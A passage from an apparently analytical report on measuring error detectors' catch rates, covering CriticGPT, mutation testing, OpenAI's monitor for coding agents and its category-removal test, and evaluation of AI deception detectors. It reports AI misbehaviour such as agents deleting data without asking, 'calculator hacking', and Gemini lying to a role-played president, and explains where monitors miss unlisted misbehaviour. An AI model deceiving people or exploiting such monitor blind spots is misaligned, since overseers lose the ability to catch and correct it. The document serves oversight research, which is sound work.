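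However, the checker may treat papers from different years differently for other reasons. Many of its false flags came from faulty conversion of PDFs to text, which in one case lost a square root sign, and others from unusual notation. Both could change as templates and writing habits change. GPT-5's training data may also cover some years' topics better than others. None of the five papers with planted mistakes is from 2025, and each contributed only 18 mistakes, too few to compare years. Planting the same mistakes in papers from 2021 and 2025 would show whether the checker is better at finding that kind of mistake in the later papers. Checking a random sample of flags from each year would show whether precision had changed. Similar increases at other venues are weaker support than they seem, because they were measured with the same checker, and any drift in its behaviour would probably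 affect all three venues.

### CriticGPT on inserted and natural bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an early code critic from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on two sets of known bugs, one planted and one natural, which were unrepresentative in different ways.

For the set of inserted bugs, contractors added subtle errors to ChatGPT's answers. They could run a critic on their work and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this check strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The natural set contained errors ChatGPT had made on its own, taken from answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear problem, so it included only errors that a person had noticed. The inserted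 bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

The main measurements also differed:

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI chose them | Contractors made them hard for a critic to find | A rater had already found them |
| Main measure of detection | Whether the critique mentions the inserted bug | Whether the critique leaves out any clear and severe problem |
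| How often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's | More than 80% | 62.8% |

The measure for natural bugs is stricter in one way than the catch rate used for inserted bugs, because a critique can mention the known bug and still fail by leaving out another. A difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show that one kind of bug is harder to catch.

The preference rates for both sets come from the same question, and CriticGPT's advantage was clearly smaller on natural bugs. But preference also depends on style, false claims and the quality of the human critique. People wrote more complete critiques of the natural bugs, so those critiques were harder for CriticGPT to beat. A preference rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that CriticGPT caught 62.8% of natural bugs.

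The most useful evidence comes from comparing critics. A version of CriticGPT without its final search step missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which made up most of its training data. A developer who compared the two critics only on inserted bugs might have picked the worse one for natural bugs.

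Other comparisons support using planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received more computing power in training than CriticGPT, and CriticGPT did better on both sets than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount. The search step generally improved results on both sets. Contractors also agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was complete. A planted error gives everyone the same clear question to answer, which helps when people can't agree on what the natural errors are.

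CriticGPT also found natural errors that raters had missed. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT criticised. But they show that a set of natural errors collected from human ratings can leave out many that are harder to notice.

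In a different experiment, OpenAI used automatic tests to identify natural errors, so nobody had to notice them first. It sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors then tried to pick the correct solution in each pair, with or without an early critic's help. The critic didn't help significantly, and the researchers concluded that it couldn't spot the bugs. OpenAI's natural errors therefore ranged from those a rater had already found to those its critic could hardly find, so a single catch rate would depend heavily on the proportion of each in the sample.

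### Artificial and real faults in software testing

Software testing researchers have compared catch rates on planted and natural errors more directly. Their detector is a test suite, a set of checks that a program should pass, and its catch rate is the share of faulty versions that fail at least one check. They often measure this rate with *mutants*, copies of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as replacing < with <= or deleting a statement.

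*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants, which are faults made by simple mechanical changes to code, with natural faults and faults planted by hand. The natural faults were 38 bugs found in a European Space Agency program. The hand-planted ones were about 130 bugs in seven smaller programs, written by people trying to be as realistic as possible. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each suite caught with the share of known faults it caught. They concluded that the mutants resembled the natural faults, while the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect.

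This is good evidence for one kind of planted error, but it has two limitations. All the natural faults came from a single program, which had no hand-planted faults, so differences between programs may explain part of the result. The researchers also dropped every mutant that no test caught, assuming the change had no effect on the program's behaviour. This was the only practical choice with thousands of mutants, but it may have removed some genuine faults that were very hard to catch. Undiscovered faults in the space program were missing for a similar reason.

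Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used many more natural faults, 357 from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they took the test that exposed it and checked whether adding that test to the existing suite caught any additional mutants. If it did, the natural fault is *coupled* to a mutant, and a developer improving the suite by trying to catch more mutants would have some reason to write a similar test.

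They found such a link for 262 of the 357 faults, or 73%. Of the other 95 faults, 25 needed a stronger version of an existing type of mutation and 7 needed a new type. For the remaining 63, or about 18% of all faults, they found no obvious mutation that would work. The share without a link ranged from 17% in one program to 36% in another, so a figure from one codebase may not apply to the next. Some of the missing types are ordinary. For example, six faults involved swapped arguments in a method call, which Pradel and Sen planted in JavaScript but the standard mutation tools didn't produce.

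The 73% link measures how often a test that finds a real fault gets any credit in a score based on mutants. It isn't a catch rate, and it doesn't show that mutants and real faults are equally easy to catch. Just and colleagues also found that test suites that caught more mutants were significantly more likely to catch the real fault, and that this relationship was stronger than the one for the share of code the tests execute. This supports using mutants to decide which of two test suites is better. But estimating the total number of errors from the number detected requires the catch rates for mutants and real faults to be equal. If one suite catches 80% of mutants and 40% of real faults, and another catches 60% and 30%, mutants rank the suites correctly, but the estimated totals would be half the true ones.

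The natural faults in this study were also a selected group. The researchers started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept only faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. The final set therefore contained only faults that somebody had found, fixed and written a working test for.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, an older paper, directly tested Mills's assumption that planted and natural errors are about equally hard to find. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and planted one error at a time, which gave 408 faulty versions. They then measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors were extremely hard to expose, and so were some natural ones. The researchers considered this support for the assumption.

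But errors of the same type were not equally hard to catch, which is a problem for reweighting by category, as in the study of AI papers. If one maths mistake is obvious and another takes an expert an hour to find, the category "maths" doesn't determine the catch rate, and natural mistakes could be mostly the hard ones. In the experiment, planting an error also occasionally corrected a natural one, which reduced the number of natural errors the tester was trying to count.

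### Clear-cut cases in medicine

Medical researchers had a similar problem when they tested diagnostic methods on people who were obviously ill and people who were obviously healthy. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that such studies can make a test look better than it will be in practice, where many patients have early disease or another condition with similar symptoms. This is called a *spectrum effect* because a test's accuracy depends on the spectrum of cases it is used on.

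Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in 1999 by comparing studies of different designs. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two detector rates in a single number:

[c / (1 − c)] / [f / (1 − f)].

This ratio was about three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared people known to have a disease with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary patients.

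For the company with the customer-service assistant, a threefold difference would be serious. Its catch rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 1% give an odds ratio of 891. If the ratio on ordinary answers were 297 and the false alarm rate were still 1%, the catch rate would be 75%, and the estimated error rate would rise from 1.12% to 1.35%. If the catch rate stayed at 90% instead, the false alarm rate would be 2.9%. That is more than the 2% of answers the detector flagged, so the correction formula would give a negative error rate. The odds ratio alone doesn't show whether the measured catch rate is too high or the measured false alarm rate is too low.

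Wrong and correct answers can be collected separately without causing the problem if each group is a random sample. The problem arises when someone chooses textbook examples of each. A tester who plants glaring errors in carefully checked answers does much the same, and will probably get a catch rate that is too high and a false alarm rate that is too low. But the medical comparison doesn't fit every set of planted errors. OpenAI's contractors and the people who planted faults by hand for software research tried to make errors subtle or realistic, and their errors were harder to find than the natural ones used for comparison.

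### Can planted errors be made more natural?

One response is to train a model on natural errors so that it can plant similar ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest this for code, because the bugs people inserted differed so much from those language models make. Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel had already tried it for grammar in *Wronging a Right* (2018). They used corrected essays by learners of English to train a neural network to turn correct sentences into faulty ones.

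The individual errors were convincing. When the researchers mixed 50 generated sentences with 50 faulty sentences by real learners, a person asked to pick out the generated ones found only 14% to 28% of them across three versions of the method. But the generated set had a different mix of error types. Spelling mistakes made up 11% of the real errors and only 1% to 4% of the generated ones, probably because the network had learned specific misspellings and those words rarely came up again. Among errors classified by part of speech, nouns accounted for 13% of the real ones and 35% to 43% of the generated ones. Part of the difference may be because different people classified the two sets.

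A difference of that size can noticeably change a catch rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors in nouns and 50% of errors in other parts of speech. It would catch 55% of the real errors but 67% of the generated errors in the version with the most noun errors. A developer who checked only whether each planted error looked realistic would not notice the gap.

Adding the generated errors to an existing grammar checker's training data still raised its score on learners' essays from 48.2 to 55.6, on a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and catch rate. Training data can help even if the mix of errors is wrong, because the detector only has to learn what errors look like. But to estimate an error rate, a developer also needs planted errors that are, on average, as easy to catch as natural ones.

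A developer has to know how common each type is among natural errors to correct the mix, which requires a collection of natural errors found without the detector's help. Running the detector on that collection would also show directly whether it catches natural errors as often as planted ones. If the AI-paper checker catches 60% of planted mistakes but only 45% of natural ones, a study would need about 170 independent mistakes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 6.5 mistakes per paper, experts could collect 170 natural mistakes from about 26 papers if they found every one. They would need more papers to allow for missed mistakes and for clustering within papers, and the hardest mistakes to find would still be under-represented.

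## What can be said about error types missing from the calibration set?

Adjusting a catch rate for a different error mix requires a catch rate for every type of error in the mix. A calibration set can't provide one for a type it doesn't contain. A type may be missing because nobody had thought of it or because no earlier model made that kind of mistake. The company with the customer-service assistant might still hope to notice a new type from a rise in flags, but that depends on how often the detector flags the new errors compared with correct answers.

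### A common error that leaves the flag rate unchanged

Let k be the share of outputs with an error of a known type and u the share with an error of a new type. The detector flags known errors at the rate c, new ones at an unknown rate cᵤ, and correct outputs at the rate f, so

p = ck + cᵤu + f(1 − k − u).

Collecting the terms gives

p − f = (c − f)k + (cᵤ − f)u.

If the detector flags new errors exactly as often as correct outputs, cᵤ equals f and the last term is zero for every value of u. The flag rate is then the same whether the new type is absent or appears in most outputs, so running the detector on more outputs can't distinguish the two cases. The correction formula returns only k, the rate of known errors.

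The table shows three situations in which the company would see the same 2,000 flags among 100,000 answers. In each, the assistant makes 1,124 errors of known types, and the detector flags 1% of errors of new types and 1% of correct answers.

| New errors | Flags on known errors | Flags on new errors | Flags on correct answers | Total flags | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,011 | 0 | 989 | 2,000 | 1.1% |
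| 1,124 | 1,011 | 11 | 978 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| 10,112 | 1,011 | 101 | 888 | 2,000 | 11.2% |

Reviewers who read the flagged answers would eventually find the new error type, but those answers are a poor place to look for it. In the middle row, about 0.6% of flagged answers (11 of 2,000) contain a new error, compared with 1.1% of unflagged answers.

A detector can also flag new errors less often than correct answers. For example, it might tend to flag answers full of caveats, while the new errors are confident answers to questions that needed a caveat. The company would then see fewer flags as the assistant made more of these errors.

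### Bounds on the company's error rate

Without further assumptions, the flag rate puts no useful upper limit on the error rate, because the new type could account for nearly all the answers that don't contain a known error. The company can get a limit by assuming something about how common the new type is or how well the detector catches it. If w is the new type's share of all errors, then

θ = (p − f) / [(1 − w)c + wcᵤ − f].

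| Catch rate on the new type | Error rate if half of all errors are new | Error rate if nine-tenths are new |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as for known types | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 1%, the false alarm rate | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| 0% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

These figures ignore sampling error, which would widen the range further.

A minimum catch rate across all error types is enough to put an upper bound on the error rate, even if the company knows nothing about the error mix. If the detector catches every type at least 30% of the time, the error rate can't exceed 0.01 / 0.29, or 3.4%. With a minimum of 10%, the limit is 11%. The company would therefore learn more from showing that its detector catches every type moderately well than from raising the catch rate on known types from 90% to 99%, which would lower the estimate only from 1.12% to 1.02%.

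The calibration set can sometimes put an upper limit on the new type's share of errors. If the company's 500 known errors were a random sample of all the assistant's errors, any type that made up 0.6% or more of them would have at least a 95% chance of appearing in the set. Many rarer types could still add up to a large share. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the total share of missing types by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once by the sample size. If 20 of the 500 errors were the only ones of their type, about 4% of the assistant's errors would belong to types missing from the set. Even if the detector flagged those errors no more often than correct answers, the error rate would be only 1.17% instead of 1.12%.

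This works only for a random sample of natural errors that people found without using the detector. It doesn't work for planted errors, because the tester chose their types. It also doesn't cover types that appear only after the company changes the model or receives different questions.

### Leaving out one type at a time

A developer can estimate the catch rate on a new error type by treating a known type as if it were new. With a trained detector, the developer retrains it without examples of that type. With a language model that follows a written checklist, the developer can instead delete the item for that type. The developer then measures what fraction of the errors of that type the detector catches. Repeating the test for each known type gives a set of catch rates on types the detector was not prepared for.

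OpenAI reported a test of this kind in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026. The detector was a monitor that reads the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents and assigns each case a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. A later card, whose levels are similar but not directly comparable, defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

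OpenAI labelled each case with its true category, then reran the monitor with that category either deleted from the prompt or stripped of almost all its detail. The table compares the results with the monitor's ordinary catch rates.

| Cases | Scored 3 or higher | Scored 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% | Not reported |
| 63 real transcripts labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
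| Severity-3 cases with their category removed | Less than half | 95% |

The ordinary catch rate already depends heavily on what counts as severity 3. If all 84 real transcripts counted as severity 3, the monitor would have caught about 76% of them at that level.

### Twenty-one transcripts, 210 classifications

OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, so 97.6% corresponds to 205 of 210 classifications. If these had been 210 different transcripts, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 94.5% to 99.2%. Repeated runs on the same transcript are much weaker evidence because they add no new examples of misbehaviour. They are still useful for measuring the monitor's consistency, since a language model's verdict can vary between runs. The five misses could all come from one transcript that the monitor missed half the time, or from five that it missed once each.

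If the correlation between runs on the same transcript is 0.5, then by the clustering formula given earlier, the 210 classifications carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 transcripts in every run, its true catch rate on such cases could be as low as 87%, by the same reasoning as for other perfect scores.

A small set is also likely to leave out whole types of misbehaviour. If one type makes up a twentieth of severity-3 cases, 21 randomly chosen transcripts have a 34% chance of including none of it. With 210 transcripts, the chance is about 1 in 50,000.

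The measured catch rate also depends on how the 21 transcripts were found, which the card doesn't explain. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read transcripts that the monitor has scored 3 or 4. If the 21 came from that review, an earlier run of the monitor had already caught them all, and the catch rate would be too high for the same reason as in verification bias.

### Which cases reach a person

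In the removal test, fewer than half of the cases still scored 3 or 4. This result matters most because reviewers mainly read cases with those scores. The monitor gave nearly all the cases at least a 2, so it usually detected a problem but rated it as less serious. If half of all severe cases belonged to categories missing from the prompt, and the monitor scored 45% of those at 3 or higher, its overall catch rate at the review threshold would be about 71% instead of 97.6%.

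Reviewers could catch more errors by reading cases with lower scores, but there are far more of those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. The monitor scored 34 of the new model's responses at severity 3 or higher, and about 7,400 at severity 1 or 2. Reviewers who read everything down to severity 1 would have to read more than 200 times as many responses. Stopping at severity 2 would take less work, but the card gives only a combined figure for severities 1 and 2.

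In April, OpenAI said it was developing extra monitoring stages that would forward cases scored 1 or 2 if they looked new or unusual. This could avoid most of the extra reading, but a detector would still have to judge which cases look unusual, and its catch rate on new error types would also be unknown.

### Are removed categories like unknown ones?

The company could use a removal test to estimate the missing catch rate in its bounds. If its detector caught every left-out type at least half the time, the error rate would be at most 0.01 / 0.49, or 2.0%, however many of the errors were new. But this bound holds only if the detector catches unknown types at least as often as the worst left-out type. An average over all types, such as the 95% in the GPT-5.5 card, doesn't give that minimum, because the detector could catch nearly all errors of one type and far fewer of another.

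There are also reasons to expect a detector to do worse on unknown types than on known types whose descriptions have been removed from its prompt. A category is on the list because somebody noticed it, so listed categories are probably easier to recognise than unlisted ones. Categories can also overlap, so a monitor without the description of destructive actions might still flag an agent for deleting a user's files because the agent had ignored the user's instructions. And a monitor built on a language model will have been trained on text about deleted files and invented results, so removing a paragraph from its prompt doesn't remove what it learned about them.

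On the other hand, a new type of misbehaviour could be easy to catch. The monitor's list also includes a general category for misbehaviour that fits none of the others, which it could use for unknown types. The removal test is good evidence that the monitor relies on its descriptions to judge severity, but only weak evidence about how often it would catch misbehaviour nobody has described.

The number of categories also limits the evidence about new error types, because each category is only one example, however many transcripts it contains. OpenAI raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11 when it prepared the Astra card. A detector that passed the removal test on all of 6 categories drawn at random from a larger collection could still fail on up to 39% of that collection, at 95% confidence. With 11 categories, it could fail on up to 24%. Unknown categories are hardly a random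 draw from the same collection, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The alignment sections of two later cards, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, don't report another removal test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI instead searched simulated conversations for new classes of misbehaviour and found none. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have found such classes, and the card doesn't give the search's catch rate. The same card mentions "calculator hacking", a behaviour that first emerged in GPT-5.1 Thinking, so a calibration set made entirely from earlier models' natural errors could not have included it.

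Flags can reveal a new error type if the detector catches at least some of those errors. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI sorted flagged cases into recurring patterns, defined by the user's situation and the harmful action. After human review, these patterns covered 86.4% of the flagged classifications. The other 13.6% may include types that the list doesn't yet describe, but they can't include types that the monitor never flagged.

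### When nobody can label the errors

Catch rates are even harder to estimate for types of error that have no real examples people can label with confidence. The highest severity level in the Astra card is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered it, so any catch rate for that level has to be measured on synthetic cases.

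Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Labelling an example therefore requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do, as well as whether its statement is false.

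One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice misleads Alice, but it may only be carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door to go out and play may understand that this misleads its owner, or may only have learned that whining works. The second explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

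Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is trying to deceive anyone. In one example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility containing classified documents and must answer the president's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. They caution that asking about realism may itself make a model more suspicious. But if Gemini took the prompt as fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone, and a detector that didn't flag its answer would be right even though the benchmark would count a miss.

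A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

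Wrong labels like these can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a calibration set contains 100 examples labeled as deception, but only 40 are strategic deception and the other 60 are role-play. One detector catches 36 of the strategic cases and correctly flags none of the role-play, so its measured catch rate is 36%. Another flags all the role-play and none of the strategic cases, and its measured catch rate is 60%.

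### Five ways around the missing labels

Smith and colleagues consider five of the ways researchers have proposed to manage without labels that are certain. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its reasons for making them. These are much easier to obtain than examples of strategic deception, and a model must be able to make them to deceive strategically. But the researcher still has to know what the model believes in that context and decide whether a fictional character's line counts.

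Another is to take labels from the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But this method labels a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so the calibration set includes the missing error type among its correct examples. A detector that reacts only to written intentions could then get a perfect score, while a better detector's catches of the other deceptions would count as false alarms.

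Researchers can also train a model to deceive or to hold a chosen belief. For instance, they can train it on many documents that treat a false claim as true, then study what it says about that claim. They still need to check that the training worked, using the same kinds of test as for any other belief. A study that Smith and colleagues cite found that such training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Training a model to lie more often may also produce only a reflex.

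Studying agents in realistic settings gives researchers more evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. But these settings also allow more innocent explanations for an agent's behavior, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. The remaining option is to test detectors on simple forms of deception and hope that they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they don't predict that it will fail. A developer would need evidence that it has worked before doing something as drastic as halting a deployment because of a detector's flags.

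How widely the argument applies depends on whether the label has to include intent. A company can check its mail records to see when its assistant falsely claims to have sent an email. It can then measure a detector's catch rate on those claims without deciding whether the assistant meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues agree that a clearly specified behaviour in current models is a useful target and would be easier to make progress on. But a catch rate measured on false claims about emails can't be assumed to hold for a model that plans to mislead its developers.

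### Can two searches reveal what both missed?

The previous section described how to estimate the total number of errors from two people's independent lists, a method ecologists call *capture–recapture*. Because it estimates how many errors both people missed, it might seem like a way to count errors of unknown types.

Suppose a batch of the company's answers contains 100 errors. The detector finds 60 of them, and staff who investigate customer complaints find 40, including 24 that the detector also found. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24, or 100. The two searches found 76 different errors, which leaves 24 that both missed.

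The next table shows what happens if the batch also contains 100 errors of a new type that the detector can't find. All numbers are expected values.

| New errors that complaints lead to | Found by detector | Found through complaints | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new errors in the batch | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 | 200 |
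| 10% | 60 | 50 | 24 | 125 | 200 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 | 24 | 200 | 200 |

When neither search can find errors of the new type, every count is the same as if the type didn't exist. The confidence interval also stays the same, at about 80 to 120 in both of the first two rows, because it reflects only chance variation in the lists, not errors that both searches miss.

The last row is more encouraging. Although the detector finds none of the new errors, the estimate is correct because complaints lead to 40% of both types. In general,

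estimated total / true total = (average catch rate of A × average catch rate of B) / average of (A's catch rate × B's catch rate),

where all the averages are over every error in the batch and, for any given error, one search's success doesn't affect the other's. If B is equally likely to find every error, its catch rate cancels and the estimate is right, whatever A's blind spots are. The second search doesn't have to find many errors, but it has to find all types equally well.

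Two language models are unlikely to meet this condition, because they have learned from similar text and a developer may give both the same list of things to look for. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, no reviewer caught more than 31% of the errors that depended on the operational context. If both models do badly on the same type of error, the errors they find will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

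The same method can estimate the number of error types instead of the number of errors. If one search finds eight types and another finds six, with four in common, the estimate is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12 types, two of which neither search found. But some types are much more common than others, and both searches will tend to find the common ones, so the estimate is likely to be too low. It also doesn't show what the missing types are or how often they occur.

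### User reactions as a second search

A search based on how people react to a model doesn't need a list of error types. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses language models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems by theme.

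This process found some problems that would be hard to spot in ChatGPT's answers alone. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either particular cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows without asking. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, which would have been harmless in a single message.

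The language models also found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. This is evidence that the method can find types that aren't on a list, although these differences were already known from user comments and release notes.

The search is much weaker as a way to count errors. Sheahan reports that conversations in which the mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. If a tenth of conversations got worse in this way, they would account for about 18% of all conversations with violations, and the search would never examine the other 82%.

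The search also depends on luck. The models flagged one conversation, about a possible scam, because messages the user was preparing for somebody else expressed distress. A second language model would share some of the search's blind spots, because the search also relies on a language model to decide whether ChatGPT did anything wrong.

Sheahan tested the models that make these judgements on a set that combines real conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Newer models did better, with higher F1 scores and severity ratings closer to those of human experts. But the set has a larger share of problem cases than ordinary traffic, so precision, and therefore F1, would probably be lower in ordinary use. The test also can't measure the catch rate on problems that the experts didn't recognise.

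Customer reactions would be most useful to the company for discovering new error types. If several customers complained about the same unfamiliar mistake, the company could collect examples, label them and measure how often its detector catches them. But a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. If the detector also treats that answer as correct, neither method will reveal the error, and the company's counts will be the same as if it didn't exist.

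## Can unlabelled inputs show that the catch rate has moved?

A developer can't see which unchecked outputs contain errors, but can see how long they are, what language they are in and what they are about. If the detector's catch rate depends on such features, a change in them may indicate how far the catch rate has moved. Researchers have developed several methods that use unlabelled data in this way, mostly to predict how accurate an image classifier will be on new pictures. Each method relies on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old, and unlabelled data can test at most part of that assumption.

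### Weighting the calibration set

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the errors in short outputs and 60% of those in long ones. In the calibration set, 80% of the errors are in short outputs, so the catch rate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

If only 20% of the errors in the target outputs are in short ones, the catch rate there is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

*Importance weighting* makes this adjustment by weighting each calibration example by its kind's share of the target data divided by that kind's share of the calibration data. An error in a short output gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and one in a long output gets 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Suppose the detector caught 380 of the 400 calibration errors in short outputs and 60 of the 100 in long ones. The weighted catch rate is (0.25 × 380 + 4 × 60) / (0.25 × 400 + 4 × 100), or 67%. Shimodaira proposed such weights for fitting statistical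 models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). They are meant for *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Here the 95% interval for the catch rate widens from plus or minus 2.8 points to plus or minus 7.7, because most of the weight falls on only 100 errors.

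A more serious problem is that the weights must reflect how the errors are distributed, but the developer can see only how the outputs are distributed. Suppose 80% of outputs are short and the old model errs on 5% of both short and long outputs, so 80% of its errors are in short ones. A new model writes the same proportion of short outputs, but errs on 1% of them and on 16% of the long ones. Only 20% of its errors are in short outputs, and the catch rate drops from 88% to 67%. Weights based on the lengths of all outputs would still equal 1, so the developer would still estimate 88%.

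In general, the correct weight for an error in an output with features x is proportional to

(target share of x / calibration share of x) × (target error rate at x / calibration error rate at x).

Unlabelled outputs supply only the first ratio. The developer can ignore the second if it is the same for every x, which is plausible when the same model receives a different mix of questions. It is less plausible for a new model, which will rarely improve by the same factor on every kind of question.

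More detailed features reduce this problem but make the weights harder to calculate. As long as the facts stay the same, whether an answer is wrong depends on the question and the answer, whichever model wrote it. If x were the full text of both, the second ratio would therefore be 1 even for a new model. But hardly any target output would then have a match in the calibration set, so there would be no way to calculate the weights.

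Even with coarse features, some target inputs may have no counterpart in the calibration set. Suppose a tenth of the target errors are in Tamil answers, the calibration set has no Tamil, and the weighted catch rate for the other nine-tenths is 67%. The overall catch rate could be anything from 60% to 70%, depending on how many of the Tamil errors the detector catches. A program that averages over the weighted calibration examples would still report 67%, with no warning that Tamil was missing. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that such coverage can require many examples when the aim is to train a classifier for a new population. Even under very strong assumptions, the number needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

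### Tests for changed inputs

A developer can instead test whether the inputs have changed at all, and recalibrate if they have. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images. A typical test reduces each input to a few numbers, compares their distribution in the old and new data, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. One version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than guessing on inputs held back from training. The version that worked best compared an existing classifier's outputs on the old and new inputs.

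An alarm shows that the inputs differ in the respects the test measures, which may have little to do with the catch rate. With 100,000 outputs in each set, a fall in the share of short outputs from 80% to 79% would be more than five standard errors, so a test would almost certainly detect it. If the share of errors that occur in short outputs also fell by one point, the catch rate in the example would fall by only 0.35 points. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise objects that these tests are independent of a model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive.

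The catch rate can also move when a test finds no change in the inputs. A test on length would miss the new model that errs mainly on long outputs. In Fiedler's biology test, both models answered the same questions, so a test on the questions would have found no change, yet the judge's false alarm rate was far higher for one model than for the other. A test on the answers might have found a difference, but it couldn't have shown whether the judge's rates had moved. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a change can disappear when a test reduces inputs to a few numbers, although they think this is very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the test.

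Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) create many slightly different versions of a classifier by varying its last layer. On many samples of ordinary data, they record how often the original classifier and the version that disagrees most with it give different answers. They raise an alarm if the disagreement on new data is higher than nearly all the recorded values, because such versions tend to disagree more on inputs that the classifier handles badly. In tests on images and hospital records, the method had few false alarms on harmless changes and detected harmful ones about as well as earlier methods. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and an alarm doesn't provide a new catch rate for the correction formula.

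### Predicting accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to predict the new accuracy itself. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses the confidence a classifier attaches to each answer, such as the probability it gives its top choice:

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples and measure its accuracy, say 90%.
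2. Find the threshold that 90% of the confidence scores on those examples exceed, say 0.71.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target inputs. If 82% of the scores exceed 0.71, the predicted accuracy is 82%.

The number of examples below the threshold has to match the number the classifier gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same examples. The threshold is chosen to make these numbers match on the old data, and the method assumes that they still match on the new data.

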